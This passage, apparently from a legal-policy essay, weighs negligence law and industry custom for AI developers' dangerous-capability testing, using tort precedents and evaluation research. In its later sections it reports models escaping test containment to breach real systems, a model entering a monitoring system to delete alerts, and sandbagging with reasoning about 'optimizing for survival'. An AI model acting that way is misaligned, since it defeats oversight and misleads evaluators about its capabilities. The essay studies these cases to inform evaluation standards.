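Those who bear the risk are mostly strangers to the company, not clients. The hospital that a thief attacks with Larkfield's model may never have heard of Larkfield, so it has none of the client's trust on which the New Jersey court based malpractice claims. That alone doesn't rule out professional status, since a structural engineer works for a client but the building can fall on anyone. But according to Choi, courts have stopped deferring to engineers, among other groups, so engineers are a poor precedent for a developer who wants deference.

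### Creating a profession by license

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, proposes in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) to make AI engineering a profession. Anyone building commercial AI products would need a license from a federal board of practitioners and members of the public. Accredited schools would train engineers, professional bodies would write detailed technical and ethical standards, and tribunals would punish engineers who broke them. *Licensing AI Engineers* (Schneier, 2024) connects the proposal to the older idea of licensing software engineers the way states license lawyers and architects.

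Choi thinks licensing is neither necessary nor sufficient for customary care, but Sharma predicts that courts will refuse to apply customary care to AI engineers unless the engineers hold a license that depends on following mandatory standards. The computer malpractice cases suggest that she is right about how courts behave. She also criticizes Choi for treating the field's youth and lack of consensus as reasons to hesitate, because she sees them as the reasons to organize a profession that can make the field mature.

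Sharma's plan addresses the problem of employees by letting licensed AI engineers refuse orders that would make their work careless. A hospital similarly can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean careless treatment. She also wants one person to answer for the whole product. Her example is the 1981 walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer argued that others were responsible for the part that failed, but a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that whoever puts their seal on the final design is responsible for all of its structural elements. At Larkfield, a licensed engineer would have to sign the rule-out, and could lose the license for signing one that the evidence didn't support. Sharma leaves the board to decide whether model testing counts as AI engineering, so this requirement might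 not apply to the rule-out.

She would also make professionals liable to people who are not their clients. Courts gradually allowed such people to sue professionals such as accountants, and she expects a similar duty to make AI engineers more cautious. But the engineers could defend themselves by showing that they had followed customary practice, or a minority view with responsible support. Someone who was not a client could therefore sue an engineer and still lose because the engineer had followed a weak custom.

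The main difficulty is that a license can't supply knowledge nobody has. Sharma replies that all professions work with incomplete knowledge. She notes that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that standards can still forbid the worst conduct. In an interview with Fordham, she said AI development does have standards. Her reply is persuasive about minimum competence. A board could discipline a tester who gave a model one plain instruction and declared it harmless, but it could not tell Larkfield how much three more weeks of training would have raised the score, or how many successes out of forty would make the model dangerous. Sharma's own history of medicine illustrates this limit. As American medicine professionalized, its schools began to require new subjects such as bacteriology, which scientists had to develop before any board could examine students on them.

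A profession might help evaluators learn more. Sharma wants AI companies to share information about serious risks and useful precautions, as airlines now do with safety incidents. Evaluators could learn a lot from cases where others wrongly ruled out a risk. She accepts that creating the profession could take years. The standards she most admires, in the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, took thousands of experts six years to write.

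## Industry custom and whether frontier developers have one

Unless courts start treating AI evaluators as professionals, a jury will judge Larkfield by the standard of reasonable care. Other developers' practices will be evidence of whether Larkfield met that standard, but they won't settle the question. Lawyers call a trade's usual practice industry custom, and the leading case on it is The T.J. Hooper.

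### The T.J. Hooper

In March 1928 the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose left Virginia for the north, each towing three barges of coal. They passed the harbor at Delaware Breakwater around midnight on March 8, in fair weather. The next day a gale caught them near Atlantic City, and the last barge in each tow later sank. The government broadcast forecasts by radio twice a day, and the March 8 evening forecast had predicted strong winds. Each tug had a radio, but it belonged to the captain and did not work properly.

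Four other tugs with similar tows had left Virginia the same afternoon and taken shelter at the Breakwater. Three of their captains testified that they had heard forecasts by radio. The trial judge, Coxe, found in *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.* that carrying a radio was an almost universal practice among coastwise tugs. He relied on a captain who testified for the tugs' side and put the share at 90 percent. Coxe concluded that the owner had a duty to supply working radios.

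On appeal in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand upheld the result but rejected that finding. Only one company supplied its tugs with radios, he wrote, and the rest relied on their crews, so there was "no custom at all". Both judges had the same testimony, but Coxe counted tugs with a radio on board, while Hand counted owners who provided one.

The tug owner argued that the business had not yet generally adopted radios. Hand replied that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. He didn't strictly need that passage, though lawyers remember it, because practice was divided and he could side with the owner who had thought radios necessary and call the others "too slack". He also had reasons that didn't depend on anyone's practice. A radio was cheap, reasonably reliable if maintained, and the only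 way to learn of some dangers in time. The captain of the Montrose admitted he would have gone into harbor if he had heard the forecast.

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) describes the industry custom in the case as not having radios, which makes the trade look more uniformly behind than Hand's opinion supports. Hand found that practice was divided. That finding is more useful for judging AI developers, because some of them take precautions that others skip.

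### What custom can prove

Either side in a negligence case can use custom. Judge Fuchsberg (1982) explained both uses in his opinion for New York's highest court in *Trimarco v. Klein*. A shower door made of ordinary glass had shattered and badly cut a tenant, Vincent Trimarco, as he slid it open. Experts testified that shatterproof materials had been in common use since the early 1950s. The landlord's managing agent agreed that, since at least 1965, landlords who installed new shower glass had customarily chosen plastic or safety glass.

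Trimarco used custom to show fault. If others in the trade usually remove a danger and the defendant does not, a jury may find that the defendant did not take reasonable care, provided the omission caused the injury. A defendant can also use custom to show care. Fuchsberg's example was a railroad that left the switch on a temporary siding unlocked, as railroads customarily did.

He said custom should be taken seriously because it reflects the experience of many people, shows that a precaution is practical, and gives everyone else in the trade a chance to learn about the precaution. But a jury must still find the custom itself reasonable. He quoted Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes: "What usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done". The American Law Institute agrees in its current Restatement, quoted in H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, that following custom is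 evidence of care but "does not preclude a finding of negligence".

According to Hurwitz and Lu, a company can't easily claim ignorance of a precaution that all its competitors take, but its obligations can go beyond industry custom. In Larkfield's case, a hospital would want to show that other developers train their models further on hacking tasks before a rule-out. Larkfield would want to show that they don't. Even if it succeeded, the jury could find that all developers should do this training.

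### When a practice becomes a custom

No fixed share of an industry has to follow a practice for it to count as a custom. Fuchsberg wrote that a custom need not be universal, but it must be fairly well defined and in the defendant's trade, so that the defendant either knew about it or was careless not to. Coxe found a custom when ninety percent of tugs followed the practice, but Hand thought one company was too few.

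Courts don't require a set number of years either. The evidence in Trimarco covered more than two decades, but Fuchsberg also let the jury consider whether a "growing custom" had made an old door unreasonably dangerous. A custom's age still affects how much it proves, because a long-standing practice has usually had more chances to fail. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Every competitor has had time to read it in the three years since, but developers still have little experience of rule-outs that turned out wrong.

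Why firms follow a practice also matters. In *Levine v. Russell Blaine Co.* (1937), the New York Court of Appeals heard the case of a tenant who cut her finger on a stiff fiber in a dumbwaiter rope and lost her arm to infection. The trial judge had not let her show that landlords customarily used smooth rope. The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial, but warned that landlords might prefer smooth rope for reasons unrelated to safety. In that case, the custom alone would not prove that they recognized a danger, and she would need an expert to explain why rough rope was a foreseeable risk.

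AI developers have reasons to adopt safety practices they don't believe in. In April 2025, OpenAI named three areas of dangerous capability in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which did not include political manipulation. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would handle such risks through its terms of service and by monitoring use. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which does cover harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) said the new document explains how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI may have included manipulation more because regulators ask about it than because its own view of what is dangerous changed.

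Practices that the law compels can still count toward a custom. New York had required safety glass in new shower doors since July 1973, but the law did not cover Trimarco's older door. Fuchsberg ordered a new trial because the jury had heard about the law, yet he accepted that doors installed under it could count in the statistics showing a developing custom. By the same reasoning, a plaintiff could count developers that adopt capability thresholds, even if they do so because California requires large developers to describe theirs. The count would be evidence that thresholds are practical, but much weaker evidence that developers think they work.

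### A few firms that follow one another

Custom carries weight partly because many people have tried a practice and kept it. Few companies build frontier models, and their frameworks have a common origin. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. It reports that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish them, and that four more joined later. METR has also written example frameworks, which it describes in *Published company policies* as illustrations, not recommendations. If five companies adapt a sixth company's policy, the six policies may reflect little more experience than one.

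A copied practice can still be evidence. Some of the tug captains who took shelter in 1928 were copying others, and the captain of the Waltham admitted that seeing two other tugs go in had influenced him considerably. Hand knew this and still treated the captains as impartial experts, because they had also heard a forecast that worried them. A reviewer could ask whether AI developers likewise had their own reasons for a practice. A company adds evidence if it gives its models tools during tests because its own experiments showed that tools raise the score, but adds very little if it just copied the wording from a competitor's framework.

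Firms can also follow each other toward less caution. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. If several companies reserve that option, the least careful of them can lower the standard for the rest without anyone deciding that the lower standard is safe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, recognizes the problem in a report on risk thresholds. It warns that measuring only the risk a model adds to what is already available could lead to "risk creep", while a fixed baseline could handicap a careful company if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and it does not choose between the two approaches.

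There is some evidence that the whole industry has lagged on a related precaution, keeping models contained during testing. During OpenAI's internal hacking evaluations in 2026, its models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* concluded that the industry needs stronger safety and cybersecurity standards. A plaintiff could quote that conclusion in a case about containment. It is less useful against Larkfield, which allegedly misjudged what its model could do. It may also carry less weight because OpenAI was arguing for rules that would bind its competitors.

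### What the frameworks have in common

The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements*, the fullest comparison of the frameworks, covers twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, nine say when or how often they will run evaluations, and nine state conditions for halting a release. Seven say they intend to test in a way that does not underestimate the model's full capabilities.

Whether seven is enough for a custom depends on which companies belong to the trade. Seven of twelve is a bare majority, but the seven include all six Frontier Model Forum members, so within that group the practice is universal, at least on paper. Seven is only about a third of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six of the twenty, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, as having published no framework. Coxe and Hand disagreed similarly about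 what to count. For Larkfield, the Forum's six members are probably the better comparison, since they build models that might cross a hacking threshold, while Cohere, one of the twelve, concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

The table gives METR's record for seven large developers as of December 2025.

| Developer | Risks covered | Example of a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Testing commitments |
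|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, autonomous AI research | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons | Timing and full elicitation |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Gives novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with tools available in 2021 | Timing and full elicitation |
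| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale, compared with no generative AI | Timing and full elicitation |
| Meta | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological | Uniquely enables a threat scenario, such as small low-skill groups completing complex laboratory work | Timing and full elicitation |
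| Microsoft | CBRN weapons, offensive cyber, advanced autonomy | Gives someone with a science or engineering education meaningful help with a known threat | Timing and full elicitation |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons, offensive cyber, automated AI research | Could guide malicious actors in developing such weapons | Timing and full elicitation |
| xAI | Malicious use (including CBRN and cyber weapons), loss of control | Numerical thresholds that xAI "may utilize" | Neither |

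Some of these policies have changed since. METR's index of published policies lists version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, which replaced the version 2.2 in the table. Axios reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its policy because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds.

All seven cover weapons and hacking, and most also cover AI systems that could speed up AI research or escape control. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an emerging consensus. METR found that companies typically plan to test during training, before release and after release.

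Developers agree less about who should check the results. METR found some form of oversight in all twelve frameworks, but it counted intentions as oversight, and much of the oversight is internal. At OpenAI, an advisory group of employees makes a recommendation, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) reports that member firms often differ in what they want from outside assessors and how they use them. Anthropic has gone fairly far in allowing outside review, though one developer's arrangement with one evaluator is not yet an industry custom. In early 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 and part of a broader risk report. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

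This evidence shows what developers promise better than it shows what they do. METR compares documents, and the forum describes approaches that its members have "used or considered". A count of tugs with radios would likewise have included the Hooper and the Montrose, whose radios did not work. To prove a custom, a reviewer would need test records, or witnesses who know how several companies run their evaluations. Most of those records are private, and most of the witnesses would be employees of competitors.

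### How much evidence a rule-out needs

None of METR's nine common elements specifies how sure a developer must be before it declares a model safe. Elicitation comes closest, but a promise to avoid underestimating a model does not specify when testers can stop.

The frameworks' wording suggests different answers. Amazon applies safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, so it seems able to release a model when the results leave doubt. OpenAI acted on weaker evidence when it slowed Astra because it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. It relied on a few days of evaluations and on expert assessments, as it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Larkfield's fifteen successes out of forty probably don't demonstrate that an unskilled person could break into a well-defended network, but they might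 well be too many for a company that has to rule that out. One announcement doesn't show how OpenAI treats every model, though, and Amazon may be more cautious in practice than its wording requires.

Developers also judge a model's added risk against different baselines. Suppose a new model helps a novice make a known biological weapon, but a competitor's public model already helps just as much. The new model could still cross OpenAI's threshold, because OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. It could also cross Google DeepMind's, because that baseline assumes no generative AI. Meta asks what a model would "uniquely" enable, and could argue that this one adds nothing. Two developers could therefore agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions about whether the model crosses their thresholds.

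Developers also disagree on what form the evidence should take. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on benchmark scores, while most of the others do not. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds, which it says allow flexibility while risk assessment is still young. A threshold based on a score is easy to check, but someone still has to justify the number.

Practice also keeps changing. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It called its guidelines initial and was still working on a framework to codify them. This is only one company's proposal for now, but if others adopt something similar, a custom about evidence may develop within a year or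 two.

### Two readings of premise 3

The leading frontier AI companies publish frameworks, name dangerous capabilities in advance, plan to test for them before release and commit to not underestimating the model. Premise 3 of the argument against meaningful review, that frontier AI evaluation has no accepted practice for threshold judgments, is therefore false if it means that developers share no relevant practices. The shared practices are recent and partly copied, and the law now requires some of them, but a court could reasonably call them a thin custom. A reviewer could use that custom against a developer that released a powerful model without testing it for hacking ability, because the developer could not plausibly claim that it had never heard of such tests.

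The premise that no standard exists is largely true of how much evidence justifies a rule-out. The forum writes that its report on outside assessment describes current and emerging practices because prescribed standards do not yet exist. Hurwitz and Lu similarly conclude that AI in general is in an early phase, where courts must judge reasonableness without stable reference points. Their conclusion also covers chatbots and driver-assistance systems, so it is too broad to settle the question for frontier models by itself, but the differences among the frameworks support it.

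The limited industry custom that exists helps Larkfield. The company set a threshold, tested before release, and gave the model tools, retries and more time, which its lawyers could present as evidence of care. But they could not use custom to show that these steps were enough, because the published frameworks don't agree on when a developer can stop testing.

The hospital could answer them without showing a custom. Under Hand's reasoning, it could point to a single developer that trains its models further before a rule-out and argue that this developer was right and Larkfield too lax. The argument would be weaker than it was for radios, because three weeks of skilled work costs more than a radio did and other developers may have skipped the extra training for good technical reasons. Hand also had strong evidence that the precaution would have worked, since captains who heard an earlier and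 milder forecast had taken shelter. For comparable evidence, the hospital would need results from a developer that gave a similar model the extra training and measured how much its score rose.

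## What is settled and what is disputed in testing models for dangerous capabilities

To test a model for a dangerous capability, a developer decides how the harm would happen, picks test tasks that stand in for it, draws out the model's ability (elicitation), scores the attempts, and infers from the scores whether the model has crossed the threshold. In work published in 2025 and 2026, evaluators agree on a good deal about elicitation and on much less about the final inference. They have measured how much elicitation raises a score, though mostly by giving models more computing time, not more training.

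### From a feared attack to a set of tasks

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the first two steps in detail. The company's "High" threshold for hacking, one level below Critical, covers a model that could automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or automate the search for security flaws useful to an attacker. OpenAI looked at past attacks that did severe harm and concluded that all of them required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or stay hidden. It picked a benchmark for each skill. In capture-the-flag exercises, the model breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string of text. In CVE-Bench, it attacks web applications that have real flaws. In a cyber range, it attacks a simulated network.

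Under this design, if severe harm requires all three skills, a model that lacks one is below the threshold. OpenAI ruled out an earlier model, GPT-5.2-Codex, because it wasn't consistent enough. Passing all three tests is weaker evidence than failing one, because the tests are easier than real attacks. When GPT-5.3-Codex passed them, OpenAI wrote only that it could not rule out the High level, and it applied the safeguards for that level anyway.

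A reviewer could question the list of skills because it comes from past attacks, and a criminal with an AI model might make up for poor consistency with thousands of cheap attempts. Larkfield's threshold concerns an unskilled person using the model, but its forty exercises test the model working alone. If the model can break in alone, an unskilled user only has to ask, but even if it fails, the user might help it past the point where it got stuck.

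Evaluators largely agree about what is wrong with the tasks. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, moved away from public capture-the-flag exercises because they are unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing defenders who watch the network. OpenAI concedes that its own ranges have no such defenders and less of the clutter that would distract an attacker in a real network. *Frontier AI Auditing* asks auditors to protect construct validity, which means that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and ecological validity, which means that the result holds in real conditions.

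Difficulty labels can also mislead. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports the model's results on FrontierCyber, the company's benchmark on real software and hardware. The model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for this model. A reviewer can't assume that a model that fails the top tier is far from passing it.

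### Tests that wear out

A test is saturated when models score so high that their scores no longer show which is more capable. The longest of AISI's short hacking tasks would take a skilled person 12 hours. By spring 2026, two models succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI could not put a firm upper limit on what they could do. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI as saying that without a cap on computing, success rates would be too high to calculate a limit.

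Developers respond by building harder tests, but the new scores can be hard to interpret. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the consultancy noze, reports that the model scored 100 percent on a benchmark called ExploitBench and 39 percent on a version rebuilt with security flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, in which case the 100 percent overstated its skill, or the first score may be accurate and the newer flaws harder to exploit. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

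### How far elicitation moves a score

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists other techniques besides better prompts and tools. Testers can generate several answers and choose the best, run the model inside a program that guides it through the task (a scaffold), or have several copies of the model criticize one another. According to research AISI cites, elicitation can improve performance as much as training the model with five to twenty times more computing power. AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and says current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

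The clearest measurements concern computing budgets, which evaluators count in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private hacking tests with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 rounds of action. Both let the model condense its earlier work to keep track of it. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and models released in November 2025 gained more from the extra budget than older ones. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate.

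AISI acknowledges that its samples were too small to establish exact success rates, and that it could not separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model. The upward trend is better supported, because *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern in seven models on two cyber ranges, with no plateau.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended testing beyond hacking. It gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI five attempts at each task in five benchmarks, under each of two conditions. In one condition, the model was told whether each answer was right. In the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved. In both, it could keep answering until it ran out of budget or began to repeat itself. The table shows the average gains in percentage points, except for the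 HealthBench budget gain, which is in that benchmark's own points.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from answering again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
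| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The FrontierMath figure is shaky because it comes from only 12 tasks and varied widely among models. The gains in software may be small just because evaluators already use large token budgets there. On HealthBench, extra tokens made almost no difference even though the usual budget is tiny, so a bigger budget does not always help.

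Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where answering again added 25.2 points if the model was told whether it had been right and 9.3 if it wasn't. A test that gives instant feedback probably suits hacking better than biology, because a hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in worked, while a novice growing a virus may not find out for weeks.

The effect can also be expressed as a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is extrapolated from a fitted curve. No model AISI tested finished The Last Ones, a cyber range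 that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

AISI concludes that a score still rising when the test stops is a lower bound on the model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a score that has levelled off may also understate the model's ability, because a time limit or a poor scaffold can flatten the curve.

None of these experiments trained a model further on the dangerous task, so they can't show what Larkfield's three extra weeks would have done. They do suggest a question that would take less work to answer: was the score still rising when the testers stopped after a day? Going from an hour to a day is between four and five doublings. If the extra time produced all eleven additional break-ins, each doubling added two or three, and a two-day run might have reached 17 or 18. But Larkfield added tools and retries at the same time, so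 nobody can say how much of the gain came from time. The testers could have found out by making one change at a time.

### Counting successes

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex uses a different scoring rule for each of its three hacking benchmarks. A capture-the-flag task counts as solved if any of 12 attempts works, and a cyber range scenario if any of 16 works, but CVE-Bench measures the average success rate per attempt. A model with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt would score 5 percent under the CVE-Bench rule but have a 56 percent chance of passing a cyber range scenario. Counting any success suits an attacker who can retry freely, while averaging suits one who needs consistency because every failure risks detection.

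Evaluators also have to decide what to do when a model succeeds in a way they didn't intend. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alarms that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the leak, the model failed. The system card lists the scenario as a failure, although OpenAI calls the method realistic and real companies do leave keys in log files.

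Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar correction. A better check for cheating found three more web research problems that the model had solved by unintended means. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. The change is tiny, but on a test with a few dozen tasks, three wrongly credited successes could determine whether a model is judged to have crossed a threshold.

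Small samples can make test results misleading even when nobody cheats. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version. If both versions had the same true success rate of 45 percent, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time.

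### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* quotes a finding from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The report drew on more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. A model's score will be too high if it exploits a loophole and too low if it recognizes the test and holds back.

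Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is the greater threat to a finding that the model lacks a dangerous capability. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a goal that would explain doing so. In some cases the model reasoned explicitly about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Apollo judged the overall rate of covert behavior to be low.

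Evaluators have no agreed way to correct a score for the possibility that a model recognized the test and deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments that suppressed the model's internal signals associated with recognizing a test, then measured its behavior and biology knowledge. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside reviewers usually lack. A reviewer who has only a low score and a transcript without suspicious reasoning can't rule out sandbagging, because a model may not write down its reasons.

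### Two models in AISI's hardest network

AISI's work on cyber ranges in 2026 shows how much a result depends on the setup. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company with a built-in route for attackers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route for attackers, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

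AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on December 1 that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's one unfinished run to an unrelated infrastructure problem. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in all its runs.

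The models began on an attacker's computer with access to the network but no login. Their goal was to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the company's research division. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models devised new techniques and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

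AISI listed many test conditions that a reviewer would have to weigh. It tested the models with their safeguards off, which is the right way to measure ability but gives little evidence of what a member of the public could get them to do. Automated protection ran on the network, but no person or AI system responded to alarms, and a security team would have had most of a day to notice a typical attack. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later. A mistake in the router's setup let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

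Those conditions made the network easier to attack than AISI intended. Other conditions may have made it harder to attack than many real networks, since it had no employees to trick and no neglected old machines. AISI adds that better scaffolds, bigger budgets or a human guide might have improved the results.

The router error weakens the claim that these models can get into a hardened network from outside, because they didn't have to break through its outer layer. But the error doesn't fully explain the result, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. AISI judged that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results do fit that rating, but it refers to "many well-protected systems", so it needs evidence from more than one network.

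The token budget mattered as much as anything on AISI's list. AISI has often capped its short hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. Under that cap, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would have ended about 3 percent of the way through. The model might then have recorded twelve failures in the same network, and a developer could have offered them as evidence for ruling out the dangerous capability.

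### What forty failures can show

Chance alone can also hide a dangerous ability. Suppose Larkfield's testers build one harder network, and the model fails to break into it in forty attempts. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, the probability of forty failures in a row is (1 − p)^40. This equals 5 percent when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 7.2 percent, so forty failures are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate of about 7 percent. An attacker who made fifty attempts at that rate would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.928^50, or about 98 percent.

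Rates below 7 percent fit the forty failures better, so this doesn't mean that the true rate is probably 7 percent. At a true rate of 1 percent, forty straight failures would happen about two times in three, and at least one of fifty attempts would succeed about 39 percent of the time. The testers can't tell from the forty failures which rate is the true one.

More attempts narrow the range slowly. Larkfield would need 299 failures in a row to bring the upper limit down to 1 percent. If each attempt cost $168, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, those attempts would cost about $50,000, and the attacker's fifty would cost $8,400.

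The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, that the attempts are independent, and that the attacker works under the same conditions as the testers. If one broken tool spoiled all forty attempts, the testers learned little more than they would have from a single attempt. An attacker who had a better scaffold, learned from each failure or searched for a weaker network would do better than the calculation predicts. A defender who noticed the first attempt might prevent the other forty-nine. The 7 percent limit also doesn't account for the possibility that the model held back during testing.

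### From a score to a threshold

Evaluators still have to interpret a precise score. OpenAI compares some biology results with those of human experts. All the models in its comparison, including GPT-5.3-Codex, beat the median expert's 22.1 percent on a virology test but fell short of the median expert's 42 percent on a test about fixing laboratory procedures. A reviewer who looked only at the first test would worry more than one who looked only at the second, and neither test measures how much a model would help a novice in a real laboratory. OpenAI still treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High risk in biology.

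Extra elicitation can change a test's conclusion as well as its score. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million, which could put it over a threshold.

### Omissions a reviewer could call incompetent

No published rule prohibits these omissions. The argument against each is that evaluators who disagree about other methods all take care to avoid it, usually with modest effort.

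- Treating a refusal as a lack of ability. On one biology test GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or deflected 30 percent of the questions, which made it look weaker than it was. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it makes threshold judgments. Anthropic tests versions of its models without the safety training, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also describes tests with safeguards disabled.
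- Withholding ordinary tools. OpenAI gives models a Linux computer with common hacking software, and Irregular allowed web search when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex. AISI's checklist covers tools too. A developer that tested for hacking with a plain chat window would learn little about what an attacker could do.
- Using one small budget without checking whether the score is still rising. AISI found that a hacking attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so a few longer runs are affordable. Larkfield did extend its tests to a day, but it would be open to this criticism if nobody checked whether the model was still making progress at the end.
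- Basing a rule-out on a saturated test alone. AISI widened its margins of error when its tasks became too easy, and Anthropic turned to other evidence, including a staff survey, when Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the limits of its rule-out tests for AI research.
- Leaving the transcripts unread. When Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, the model often asked for hints or gave up, and the testers told it to continue. Without that step some attempts would have counted as failures of ability. AISI's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) describes similar checks on thousands of runs.
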